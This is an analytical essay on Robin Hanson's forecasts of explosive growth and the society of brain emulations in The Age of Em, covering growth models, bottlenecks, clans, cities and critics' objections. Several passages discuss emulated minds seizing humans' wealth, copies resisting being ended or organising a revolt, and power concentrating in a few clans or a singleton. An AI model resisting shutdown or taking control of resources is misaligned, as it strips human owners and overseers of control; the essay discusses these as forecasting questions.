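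There may not have been separate eras. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds the same history consistent with continuous acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger. If that pattern continued from a year of 1 percent growth, output would become infinite in about 200 years, so the pattern must break down at some point. Hanson had tested a curve of this kind, which went to infinity in 2004, and found an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his model of separate eras. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so his should fit more closely. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats both readings as possible. Both are reasons not to assume that growth can never speed up again, but they don't explain why copyable workers in particular should make output double every month.

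The timing is just as uncertain. Hanson counts nine doublings of the hunting economy, seven of the farming economy and ten so far of the industrial economy, which would make the next era overdue. If the 16 doublings of brain growth are a better guide, the change comes around 2075. His 2001 paper cited a median projection, based on this history, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. In 2025, world output was still growing at about 3 percent a year.

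### How fast machines can make machines

The other argument for monthly doublings is that an economy without human workers can grow as fast as its machines can build more machines. In his essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson points out that factories make workers far faster than parents and schools do, which he thought could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. He added that computers get cheaper faster than other goods, and that they would improve even faster if more people used and studied them. The 2001 model already includes the first two effects, and its learning-by-doing case includes the third, so they can't explain why the later forecast is so much faster.

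Recent estimates of how quickly industry could reproduce itself are closer to the 2001 figure. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, present-day production could double in 1.1 years if factories ran as they do now, in 0.82 years with round-the-clock staffing as in wartime, and in half a year if no machine ever stopped. A fully automated economy would probably fall between the last two. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that robots could double their own number in about a year with present physical technology, though the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A monthly doubling would therefore need equipment that reproduces itself six times as fast as today's could running nonstop. An economy with billions of emulated engineers might invent such equipment, but the forecast then depends on those inventions rather than on how fast known machines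 can be built.

Energy also limits growth. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the power went into making more panels, their number could grow by only 10% a day, doubling in about a week. An economy that ran on them could not keep growing faster than that.

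### Bottlenecks in later models

Hanson's formula treats different kinds of work as fairly easy to substitute for one another. If machine-made goods become a thousand times cheaper, people buy a thousand times as many and spend the same fraction of their income on them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume instead that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the least productive tasks limit total output. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on whatever still needs human labour. In one of their cases, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost everything ends up automated, yet growth stays steady and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income.

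This would change Hanson's result for human-only jobs. He gave them a fixed share of output and got 27-month doublings. If they are weak links, they hold back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, supply a formula for the limit. If a fraction f of tasks stays with people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output can rise by at most a factor of

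f^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With a tenth of tasks left and σ = 1/2, that is a hundredfold. With a quarter left and σ = 1/3, it is eightfold, or only three doublings, which Hanson's economy would complete in less than five years. The objection is strong for AI that can do most jobs but not all, and much weaker for emulations, which would leave people only the work that customers or the law reserve for humans.

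Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how cheap a machine worker must be. Their simplest model has no technical progress, so all growth comes from investment. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year, their definition of explosive growth, if a machine worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save. They estimated that a machine as efficient as the brain would cost about $15,000, which requires a saving rate of 20 percent. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, no saving rate is high enough at 2023 prices. An early emulation would miss the target by far more. On the 2026 estimate that one would need at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $30,000 each, it costs $300 million. Even if it thinks five times as fast as a person, that is $60 million for each human-equivalent worker, or 4,000 times too much. Explosive growth would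 then have to start with trained AI, or wait for many more years of cheaper chips. Erdil and Besiroglu thought in 2023 that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even.

### Investment and scarce resources

In Hanson's model, new capital is ready as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation anyone can run online, capital depreciates and building it in a hurry wastes money. At the default settings, doubling the world's capital stock in a year would cost one and a half times the value of that stock, or about six years of current world output. Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs even more, because a new chip plant takes roughly two years to start production.

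Hanson's 45 percent growth would also require a high saving rate, which he doesn't calculate. If investors have the logarithmic preferences he gives as an example and discount the future at 5 percent a year, interest rates would be about 50 percent, and the economy would have to reinvest about 70 percent of its output. The world now saves about 27 percent. A rate of 70 percent is conceivable if most income goes to owners who save nearly all of it, but it would leave less to spend in the early years than the growth rate suggests.

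GATE leaves out all technical progress except in AI, so its AI systems never speed up research in other fields. According to its documentation, this may make the results too conservative. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone would raise long-run growth only modestly, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it on one common estimate. Copying the best scientists could raise growth further, because it would avoid the decline in researchers' average ability that seems to have occurred as research expanded. With an estimate adjusted for ability, their formula gives growth of one and a half times the population growth rate. They expect the larger acceleration to come from machines that make more machines.

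GATE also has a single benevolent planner make every investment decision, which leaves out competition between AI companies. Hanson's model has competitive prices but no individual owners, so its growth rate would be the same whether one investor or a million owned the machines, provided total investment was the same. Fast growth is therefore no evidence that an economy of copyable workers would continue to have many owners. If rivals grew at different rates, fast growth would also leave less time for a small lead to disappear.

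Scarce natural resources can slow growth or stop it, depending on how essential they are to production. GATE can include a fixed input such as land, but leaves it out by default. Trammell and Korinek, following Hanson's 2001 paper, give natural resources a constant share of income. If that share is 5 percent and machines can replace all labour, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with one and a half times today. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, output would grow at 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, and double every three and a half years. That is slower than Hanson's result because the calculation leaves out the falling price of computers. If production needs some minimum amount of a resource, growth stops when the resource runs out, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the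 rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

Land may run short earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if the economy never used land or energy more efficiently. That growth would take about ten years at Hanson's 18-month doublings, but less than seven months if the economy doubled every month.

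## The Age of Em: clans, firms and cities

The monthly doubling comes from *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), in which Hanson tries to describe a whole society of emulations. He expects its members to belong to clans, firms and cities that differ enormously in size. He still pictures these groups competing, partly because he assumed at the start that they would.

### What the scenario assumes

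*The Age of Em* assumes that emulations arrive before any other AI that can do most human jobs. Hanson judged from past progress that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated labour. But trained AI came before emulations, and parts of the scenario depend on human loyalties that a trained AI might not have.

The book also assumes that minds remain opaque. Hanson (2012) described an emulation as a black box in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*. Nobody can join a piece of one mind to a piece of another, merge two copies whose experiences have diverged, or run only the part that is good at music. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that an owner can turn an emulation on or off, copy it, erase it, change its speed, and make a few small adjustments.

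The emulated minds are opaque, which keeps the workers separate and human enough for ordinary social science to apply. After the 2012 talk, a man in the audience suggested that everyone would eventually merge into one great individual, like a hive of bees. Hanson agreed that something like this would probably happen once people could take minds apart and rearrange them, but he had left that later period out of his analysis.

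The book assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and it describes the economy after the first upheaval has settled. Hanson chose competition because economists predict it best, and said in the talk that he wasn't ruling out concentrations of power. The book therefore partly assumes, rather than predicts, that there will be many competing owners. Leaving out the transition also matters, because that is when the first cities to host emulations and the first people scanned would gain an advantage.

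Fitch cites Hanson's estimate that the whole forecast has less than a one in a thousand chance of being accurate, though something roughly like it is more likely. Hanson told Horgan that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book, and that this one qualifies.

### Speed and cities

According to the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, emulations can run anywhere from a million times slower than a person to a million times faster, and typically run about a thousand times faster. The cost of running one is proportional to its speed, so the fastest costs a trillion times as much as the slowest. Speed alone therefore doesn't make labour cheaper, because a worker who thinks a thousand times faster also needs a thousand times as much spending on hardware.

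Running faster makes an em's skills last longer in subjective time. If the economy doubles every month, a worker at human speed would see her trade transformed many times in one career. At a thousand times human speed, a month feels like 83 years, so she could work for a subjective century without much retraining.

She could not run much faster without losing touch with her colleagues. Emulations mostly meet in virtual reality while their brains stay where they are. A meeting feels natural only if signals can make the round trip within the participants' reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second at human speed. Light travels 30,000 km in that time, which is enough for 15,000 km there and 15,000 km back. A mind that runs faster has proportionally less time to wait, so the farthest two people can be apart is

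distance = 15,000 km / speed.

At 16 times human speed this gives roughly the 1,000 km that Hanson mentioned in his talk. At a thousand times it gives 15 km, the size of a large city, and at 16 million times about one metre. *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, puts the typical speed within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed, and predicts that it will decline slowly as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them.

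Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities. Traffic limits the size of cities today, but emulations can meet without travelling, so they can pack together much more closely. About half the volume of such a city would be computer hardware and the other half pipes for cooling and transport. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson expects these cities to be near cold coasts and suggests the first might be in Norway.

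Both the long careers and the crowding depend on high speeds. The 2026 assessment put the maximum at about five times human speed. At that speed a month feels like only five months, so workers would have to retrain constantly. They could also hold natural meetings across 3,000 km, so they would have much less reason to crowd into one city.

Emulations would also divide into classes by speed, because they would like to run at the same speed as those they deal with. Hanson expects each class to be about eight times as fast as the one below. Managers and programmers would run fast, and speed would become a mark of status. Giving each emulation one vote would work badly, because a candidate could run a thousand supporters at a thousandth of full speed for the price of one full-speed worker. Weighting votes by speed would prevent this, but officials would have to monitor everyone's hardware, and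 those who spent more on computers would have more influence.

### How many originals, and for how long

In the *Introduction*, most emulations are copies of the thousand people best suited to their jobs. Hanson gave lower figures in the 2012 talk (about 300) and in his interview with Horgan ("a few hundred"). At a thousand, roughly one living person in eight million would found a major clan. With a total population of many billions and perhaps trillions, an average clan might have tens of millions to a few billion members. Hanson concedes that this concentration would spread the gains from the new era more unequally than recent transitions did.

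The first people scanned would probably be professionals at the peak of their careers, such as lawyers and software engineers, because investors would want workers they could rent out immediately. In his interview with Fitch, Hanson said developers would very soon prefer younger people, who could adapt to a new kind of life. Since the first scans would probably destroy the brain, companies might ask parents to let them scan their most promising children.

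The era lasts a year or two by the calendar. Hanson assumes the economy doubles about as many times as in earlier eras, and ten doublings at one a month take ten months. For a worker at the typical speed, a year or two would feel like one or two thousand years, somewhat less than the "several millennia" in the *Introduction*.

### What a clan does for its members

A copy shares its original's character and every memory up to the moment of copying. Hanson therefore expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. A clan would act for its members in borrowing money, bargaining over wages, buying goods and taking part in politics.

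A clan could also give its members unusually good advice. A member considering a new job or a marriage could learn how the same choice turned out for thousands of people almost exactly like her. Hanson imagines this coaching as a voice in the member's head. The advice would be less useful to members of a team with unusual customs, since few other copies would have lived under those customs.

A copy that cheats a customer may end a few hours later, leaving the customer nobody to sue, so in Hanson's scenario the law holds the copy's clan liable. This insures anyone who deals with the clan's members and gives the clan a reason to watch them closely. A good reputation also helps a clan get more of its members hired. Clans might even pay young members to attempt something impressive, which all the older copies could then boast about.

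To stay united, a clan would try to keep its members from arguing or competing with one another. They would seldom meet, and a social gathering would usually include only one copy of each person. Clans would compete with each other, and a few would dominate each occupation. If a trillion emulations bargained through a thousand clans, there would be at most a thousand independent sellers of labour, and perhaps three or four in any one trade. This would make it easier to arrange the wage cartel that worried Hanson in 1994.

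The members still own property separately. Each copy needs money for its own hardware, which it may receive as a gift or a loan when it starts, and copies then lead different lives. In Overcoming Bias' *Future Wealth Inequity*, some spend their money on more copies while others hoard or reinvest it. Hanson also thinks members would feel so secure in their clan that they would put most of their energy into their own job, team and friends. They might therefore have separate loyalties, but they could still pool their wealth, and Shulman's superorganisms would go much further than pooling wealth.

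A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality* doubted that there would be separate persons at all. He thought a clan would be more like software that firms call up for a calculation and then clear from memory. He argued that any mind that wanted to keep running when nobody needed it would lose out to minds that didn't. Hanson's assumption that minds are hard to redesign rules out the extreme version, because emulations inherit human wishes along with human skills. But Hanson accepts much of the argument, since most of the emulations alive at any moment in his scenario are copies that will stop within hours.

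### Teams and short-lived copies

Copying workers one at a time would complicate friendships, because if two friends had different numbers of copies, it would be unclear which copies were friends with each other. Hanson therefore expects firms to copy whole teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand people, who work and socialise together and then end or retire together. Each team draws its members from different clans, so nobody has to work with copies of herself. If a member becomes depressed or lovesick, the firm may replace her with a copy saved before the trouble started.

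Hanson expects this arrangement mainly in mass occupations, where firms need many identical teams. In specialised work, colleagues would start and retire at different times, as they do now. A clan would gain a great deal from being on a team that firms copy a million times, and it would share that success with the other clans on the team.

Copies that Hanson calls "spurs" would do much of the work, each splitting off for a single task and then ending or retiring. In the 2012 talk he described a plumber who splits into a thousand copies every morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and remembers a leisurely life of two-hour working days, even though the copies together spend about 99 percent of their hours working.

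A programmer could use the same method on a large piece of software. She plans the main parts and splits into one copy for each, and those copies split again for the smaller parts. Every copy remembers the plan, so nobody has to explain it. The extra copies end as they finish their parts, until one is left to test the whole program.

Short-lived copies save an employer the cost of rest, but the employer loses whatever they learn on the job. They would also be good at keeping secrets. An auditor's copy could read a firm's private files, report only violations of the law, and then end. Or a seller and a buyer could each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer that outputs only a yes or no. The seller's copy explains a secret to the buyer's copy, and the original buyer learns only whether he would want the deal if he knew the secret.

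All this requires the copies to stop when the task is over. Hanson expects them to accept this, but the reviewer in Reason saw "a huge potential source of conflict". He granted, however, that a copy with an hour of computing time has little chance to organise a revolt.

Copies could also retire to a much slower speed, which Hanson describes as very cheap. That holds for one copy, but the total cost grows quickly if a thousand retire each day. If the plumber's copies all retired to a thousandth of their working speed, each of his working days would add enough retired copies to use about as much hardware as one full-speed mind. After about 84 such days, the retired copies would use as much hardware as the plumbing business. Most of them would have to end, or run at far less than a thousandth of their working speed.

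### Managers and firms

Running managers faster would help firms grow. Hanson gave the example of a firm in which every boss has four direct subordinates. It has one person at the top and 4, 16, 64 and 256 at the levels below, for a total of 341. The top 21 spend most of their time in meetings and still find it hard to coordinate. The firm could replace them with one manager who runs 21 times as fast, and his subordinates could speed up briefly whenever they met him. His hardware would cost as much as that of the 21 people he replaced, but he would know everything they knew and would not need the meetings they held with each other.

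Firms could speed up any group that fell behind schedule, so projects would more often finish on time, though not necessarily within budget. Hanson thinks a firm would want its trainees to turn out very differently, because it can copy the best one and ignore the others, but would want its workers to perform as uniformly as possible. A few young emulations might have varied and even risky upbringings so that one of them could be copied into a million reliable employees.

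Hanson expects these firms to be larger than today's, with higher market shares and lower profit margins. Clans would buy stakes in the firms that employed their members. A worker whose clan owns part of the business has less reason to make herself look good at the firm's expense, so the firm can trust her with more. These stakes would also give the largest clans a say in running many firms.

### How unequal the groups would be

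Hanson's forecasts about group size rely on *power laws*, which describe how quickly groups become rarer as they get larger. Gabaix (2016) writes the rule for cities as

P(size > x) = a / x^ζ,

where P is the chance that a city picked at random has more than x inhabitants, a is a constant, and ζ is the exponent. An exponent of 1 is known as Zipf's law. It means that half as many groups exceed any size when that size doubles. If 1,000 firms have more than 1,000 workers, 500 have more than 2,000 and 250 have more than 4,000. Firms with 2,000 to 4,000 workers then employ about as many people in total as firms with 1,000 to 2,000, because there are half as many of them and they are twice as big. With an exponent of 2, large groups are rarer and most people are in small ones. With an exponent below 1, the few largest groups hold most of the total.

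| Group | Exponent today | Hanson's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | about 1 | about the same |
| Cities | about 1 | a handful hold most emulations |
| Families or clans | about 2 | a few hundred to a thousand clans hold most emulations |
| Individual wealth | about 1.4 | about 1 |
| Suppliers of one product | usually below 1 | a few clans in each occupation |

Overcoming Bias' *History of Inequality* explains why families are more equal in size than firms. Households that share a surname prosper or fail separately, so their fortunes largely cancel out, while a good or bad year affects a whole firm at once. *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions* shows that a model in which workers move between firms and tend to join larger ones is enough to produce a power law of firm sizes with an exponent of exactly 1, close to the data for the United States and Finland. A clan with a shared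 reputation would rise or fall as a unit, like a firm, so Hanson expects clans to become at least as unequal as firms.

Wealth would become more unequal because rich emulations needn't die and leave their money to heirs who spend it. Overcoming Bias estimates that a change in the wealth distribution's exponent from 1.4 to 1 would raise the richest person's share of world wealth from 0.04 percent to about 4 percent. A simple version of Zipf's law, in which the second-richest person has half as much as the richest, the third a third as much, and so on, gives the same result. Seven billion people would together have about 23 times the wealth of the richest, who would therefore own about 4 percent. With a trillion people, the biggest fortunes would be larger, but total wealth would be 28 times that of the richest person, whose share would fall to 3.5 percent.

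Clans don't have this protection, because copying mostly enlarges existing clans rather than creating new ones. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that no person, clan, firm, city or nation would hold more than a third of its total, and concludes that "even great concentration is consistent with robust competition". He doesn't show how he reached a third. If a thousand clans followed the same ranking rule as wealth, the largest would have 13 percent of all emulations. Lower exponents mean more inequality, so the largest clan would have a third with an exponent of about 0.7 and around 60 percent with an exponent of one half. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if clans are not much more unequal in size than firms are today.

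A few clans would probably dominate any single occupation. Hanson compares occupations to product categories, using data on 506 brands of food and 665 brands of sporting goods. In 83 percent of the 48 categories with a clear estimate, the power-law exponent for brand size was below 1, which means a few brands held most of the market. The most successful brand had 75 percent of its market. Dominance in one category doesn't usually spread to others, because firms do worse when they try to handle too many kinds of product. But if a new management method removed this difficulty, Hanson adds, firms worldwide might merge into a few. Using fast managers who know their own plans perfectly might be such a method.

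### Clan favouritism and the slow growth of the top clans

Hanson expects clans to remain numerous mainly because employers would not want to depend on one. In Overcoming Bias' *Cooperate or Specialize*, he compares clans with the extended families of the farming era, which cooperated very well but kept their members at home and gave jobs to relatives. Industrial economies needed people who would move to a city, change trades and deal fairly with strangers, so they weakened the families and gained more than they lost. A firm staffed by one clan would have the same trouble finding the right person for each job. Hanson therefore expects firms and cities to watch for favouritism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

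The comparison is a good argument that cooperation alone would not let a clan win. But it holds only if firms and cities are independent enough to turn a clan away, and some of Hanson's other forecasts make this doubtful. He expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more practical than they are today, since a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill the most trusted posts with copies of himself, which is the kind of favouritism that firms and cities are supposed to prevent.

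New clans might also find it hard to enter the market. With only a thousand common personalities, everyone would know what to expect from a "John", and Hanson expects the familiar clans to discriminate against rarer ones. An unknown mind would have to be much better at the job before anyone would risk hiring it. This would protect the established clans from newcomers, though not from one another.

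*Variations* predicts that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital as developers find more small improvements to these clans' minds, some clans have better luck with their investments, and employers learn which clan is best at which job. The speed depends on how much the clans' returns differ. Suppose a clan starts with 2 percent of all capital and its capital grows by a factor of 2.4 each month, while everyone else's doubles. It will have about 15 percent of all capital after one year and more than 60 percent after two. An era that ends within a year or two would stop many such leads before they became overwhelming, but only if the leading clan doesn't carry its lead into the next era.

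## Forecasting an emulation world with standard social science

Hanson had no data on clans or emulation cities, so his account of them is only as reliable as his method. He told Horgan that people can study the future by applying standard theories consistently, one scenario at a time. His book assumes one new technology, cheap emulations, and leaves human nature and the rest of science much as they are. He then looks for what economists, sociologists and psychologists have found about people in comparable situations.

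Hanson considers what to expect before what to hope for or fear. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he wants to know what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it, because it is hard to push the future in a useful direction without knowing where it would otherwise go. Caplan calls the result "hard social science fiction" because Hanson tries to keep to known social science, as writers of hard science fiction keep to known physics.

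When Hanson derives a forecast from theory, he often lists its assumptions. For example, his forecast of low wages assumes that some emulations are willing to be copied and that no cartel keeps wages up. A reader who doubts either assumption can therefore reject that forecast without rejecting the others that don't depend on it.

Much of the finer detail comes from measurements of people today. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. People lose about 0.1 percent of mental performance per minute of work and recover about 1 percent per minute of rest, so they need six minutes of rest to recover from an hour's work. Hanson infers that people need a break every hour or two, that firms will therefore design many tasks to take about an hour, and that many short-lived copies will last about that long. The recovery time follows from the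 measured rates, but the task length is a guess about what managers will do. They could instead replace a tired copy with a rested one after 20 minutes or three hours, depending on how long it takes to brief the new one.

### From cheap hardware to crowded cities

Hanson's argument for his forecast that most emulations will live in a few dense cities has about seven steps. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan reprints the passages on innovation and city size.

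| Step | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| More hardware makes an emulation think faster, at proportionally higher cost | Theory of computing |
| Employers mostly choose about a thousand times human speed | Judgement |
| At that speed, people can talk naturally only within about 15 km | Physics and a measured human reaction time |
| Dense cities produce more innovation | Correlation in today's cities |
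| Congestion limits city size, and minds that meet over cables cause little of it | Urban economics |
| Most emulations therefore live in a handful of huge cities, perhaps only one | Judgement |
| Cities and nations merge, and only a few nations matter | Judgement |

The correlation between city size and inventiveness may not carry over to emulations. Inventive people move to big cities and also become more inventive there, but an owner who can copy an inventive mind anywhere doesn't need a city to attract one. Hanson himself claims only that less congestion "could plausibly tip the balance" towards much larger cities.

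Caplan objects that telecommuting has done little to enlarge cities so far, and that virtual beings would lose most of the social reasons for living near one another. The delay of light overcomes this objection if emulations run at a thousand times human speed, because a reply from 1,500 km away would then take ten subjective seconds, but not if they run at five times human speed. The whole forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed, which is one of the judgements behind it.

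The final step affects how many centres of power there would be. If nearly everyone lived in one city, its government could exert power over nearly the whole economy, even if many clans and firms competed inside it. Caplan thinks large cities might lead to free-trade zones but not to mergers of nations, especially in an era that lasts only a couple of years.

### How errors build up

Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent reliable will all hold only about 35 percent of the time. The forecast about cities depends on seven steps, three of which are judgements. If each judgement has a 60 percent chance of being right and each of the other four steps has a 95 percent chance, which are plausible figures, the chance that all seven hold is about 18 percent.

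Hanson argues in his defence that many of his claims don't depend on one another. If a book makes ten independent claims that are each 90 percent reliable, the chance that all are right is 35 percent, but on average nine are right. He could therefore give the whole forecast less than one chance in a thousand of being entirely right and still expect it to be useful. In the book, he estimates that if its main assumptions hold, it will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations. Without that condition, the figure is at least 10 percent as Alexander quotes it, or 5 percent as Hanson later quoted it.

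But claims that share a premise fail together. Suppose all ten claims rest on one premise that has a 50% chance of being true. The average falls to four and a half correct claims, but the likely outcome is either about nine or almost none.

Caplan and Hanson tried to find out how much of Hanson's book depends on whether emulations would be docile. Caplan had argued that if firms copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered little to most of the book and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and judged Hanson "only 80% wrong". In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63 percent from the same comments and attributed half of those errors to Caplan's view of emulations as literally robot-like.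 By Hanson's count, Caplan rejected about a third of the sampled claims because of that view and another third for other reasons, and accepted the rest. Five pages are a small sample, and Caplan accepted several claims only as "Very vague, but ok."

Caplan also questions some of the conclusions Hanson draws from his own premises. Hanson writes that well-designed computers can be secure from disease, but Caplan sees no reason why computer viruses should trouble emulations less than germs trouble people. Hanson also expects innovation to come mostly from small improvements made on the job. Caplan asks why that would still be true when all the innovators are copies of a few people.

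Past forecasts offer another check. Hanson points to a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener whose forecasts were 80 percent correct about computers and communication and 50 percent correct about other technology. Alexander replies that most of Hanson's examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted simple quantities. The only example comparable in scope is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions at least somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q, and Alexander thinks Hanson makes the same mistake by routinely assuming that competition will lead people to the most efficient institutions.

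### Caplan on docile workers

Hanson often reasons that emulations will behave as people do in similar situations, because they are copies of people. Caplan points out in his Econlib review that firms would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. He asks why firms wouldn't choose humble workaholics who have almost no personal life and serve their employers without complaint. In a later Econlib summary, he argues that if they did, emulations would differ little from other AI, and discussing their love lives or religion would be silly.

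In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that working habits have varied widely without making people unrecognisable. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850. Employees today also accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's employees, but comparisons with people would remain useful.

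Averages across whole countries are a weak guide to such extreme selection. If firms chose one person in eight million for docility alone, and docility followed a bell curve, those chosen would be about five standard deviations above the average. But firms would select workers for their output, and a docile worker may do badly in a job that needs initiative.

The two economists therefore argued about what makes people productive. Hanson holds that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work, and that nobody motivates today's few hundred most productive people that way. Caplan replies that the research on this covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He adds that harsh quotas usually fail because slave owners don't know how much each slave can produce and punish too many of them.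 An owner of many copies of one mind would know much better how much each could produce. His point about information is good, but we can't tell from one weapons programme how much of its success came from fear.

Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and wrote a summary of about 1,600 words, concluding that he still saw no reason to expect all emulations to be slaves. The blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that some statements in the summary were wrong and others were open to dispute. An author who borrows from dozens of fields will make such mistakes, and few readers can catch them all.

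Caplan's version of the scenario would also have different centres of power. He doubts that clans would form, because emulations would own nothing and would see themselves as part of their owners' teams. The number of independent powers would then depend on how many people owned emulations. Caplan estimates that only about 2 percent of Hanson's book is about those people, and he sees this as a sign that Hanson assumes emulations are fully human. Hanson says that very little happens to biological humans during the era, but Caplan answers that, by Hanson's own account, they become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight.

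Caplan thinks emulations will probably seize humans' wealth if they are as human as Hanson assumes. Given a 0.5 percent chance per generation of emulations, he puts the risk at about 40 percent per calendar year, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their property, and he didn't dispute the arithmetic. Counting risk by generation is the weak point, because the same clans, with the same memories and contracts, might run the economy all year, and each generation need not bring a new risk.

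Caplan's methodological objection is strongest against the growth forecast. He accuses Hanson of mechanically applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. Hanson replies that bottlenecks would also have seemed to rule out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Those jumps show that growth can speed up, but not that a model estimated from today's economy will still work after another jump.

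### Alexander and McCluskey on redesigned minds

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's predictions about what would follow if cheap emulations came next, but he doubts that human nature would last long in such an economy. Hanson already allows small adjustments to minds, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander adds two that employers would want more. One is a stimulant that acts only on the relevant part of the brain, with a saved copy of the mind to restore if anything goes wrong. The other is control of the brain's reward centre, which would let employers make workers want only to do the task at hand, so they would not need to enslave them.

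Alexander also worries about institutions. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with software. Later its lenders and customers are automated firms too. Each change raises profits, but eventually the economy keeps growing even though nobody wants what it makes. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Alexander fears that capitalism and democracy will stop depending on human values, and that people won't coordinate well enough to prevent this unless something far more powerful intervenes. Such a power would be close to a singleton, so Alexander sees consolidation as a possible cure for the dangers of competition.

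In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that human habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, and that repairing them makes more sense than removing them. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and office politics help people build useful relationships. He points out that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the kind of worker firms would copy.

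This is a good argument against thoughtless workers but a poor one for leisure because, as Alexander notes, a worker can take one holiday and be saved in that rested state, so that every later copy starts out refreshed.

A reader's comment under Hanson's reply describes how small adjustments to a mind could concentrate a market. If researchers make one mind do the same work with 10 percent less computing and charge 5 percent of its wages for the licence, employers still save money. Copies of that mind could take over the occupation, and the researchers would collect their fee until somebody produced a better mind. They could keep charging it only if rivals couldn't make the same adjustment to their own workers.

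In *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey says the most uncertain assumption behind Hanson's scenario is that minds will stay too hard to understand for anyone to build a comparable AI from scratch, or drastically redesign an emulation, until emulations have lived through many subjective centuries. Hanson assumes that enhancements will at most double IQ before returns diminish. McCluskey finds Hanson's reasons somewhat plausible but expects few sceptics to accept them. He also suggests that a slightly altered emulation of a bonobo might be superhuman. He thinks the scenario is worth studying even if its probability is well below 50%.

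The assumption is especially hard to defend because the scenario removes many obstacles to brain research. Alexander points out that researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of identical copies and reload any that died. If the copies thought a thousand times faster than people, a year-long trial would take under nine hours.

### The order of arrival

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before human-level AI because progress in AI looked slow. When he informally asked AI experts, they told him their fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, while he thought emulations might need about a century. The length of the emulation era depends on the same estimate. On Overcoming Bias, he estimated that three centuries of AI progress equal twenty doublings of today's economy. If emulations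 arrive halfway through that progress, ten doublings remain for their era.

Alexander called this an uneven standard of evidence. Hanson had set aside published surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, but he had not asked neuroscientists when emulation would be possible. Hanson also cited a study of government crop research to show that more funding would speed up AI only a little. Alexander added that engineers can usually build a machine that does an animal's job before they can copy the animal. For example, they built cars without muscles and the first aeroplane without flapping wings.

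Alexander has turned out to be right. When GPT-3 was new, Hanson guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. By late 2026, trained AI was already doing work and emulations were still far off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Hanson's estimate of several centuries underestimated progress by far more.

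In another post on Overcoming Bias, written after the book, he argued that emulations could still matter if they arrived late. Old technologies often survive long beside new ones when they do varied jobs. People still walk, build with wood and read paper books. Once emulations ran on the same computers as other AI, they would share its hardware advantage and win back many jobs. He thought the book would be relevant even if emulations accounted for only a tenth of world income, and he raised to 80 percent his estimate of the chance that it would be a useful guide.

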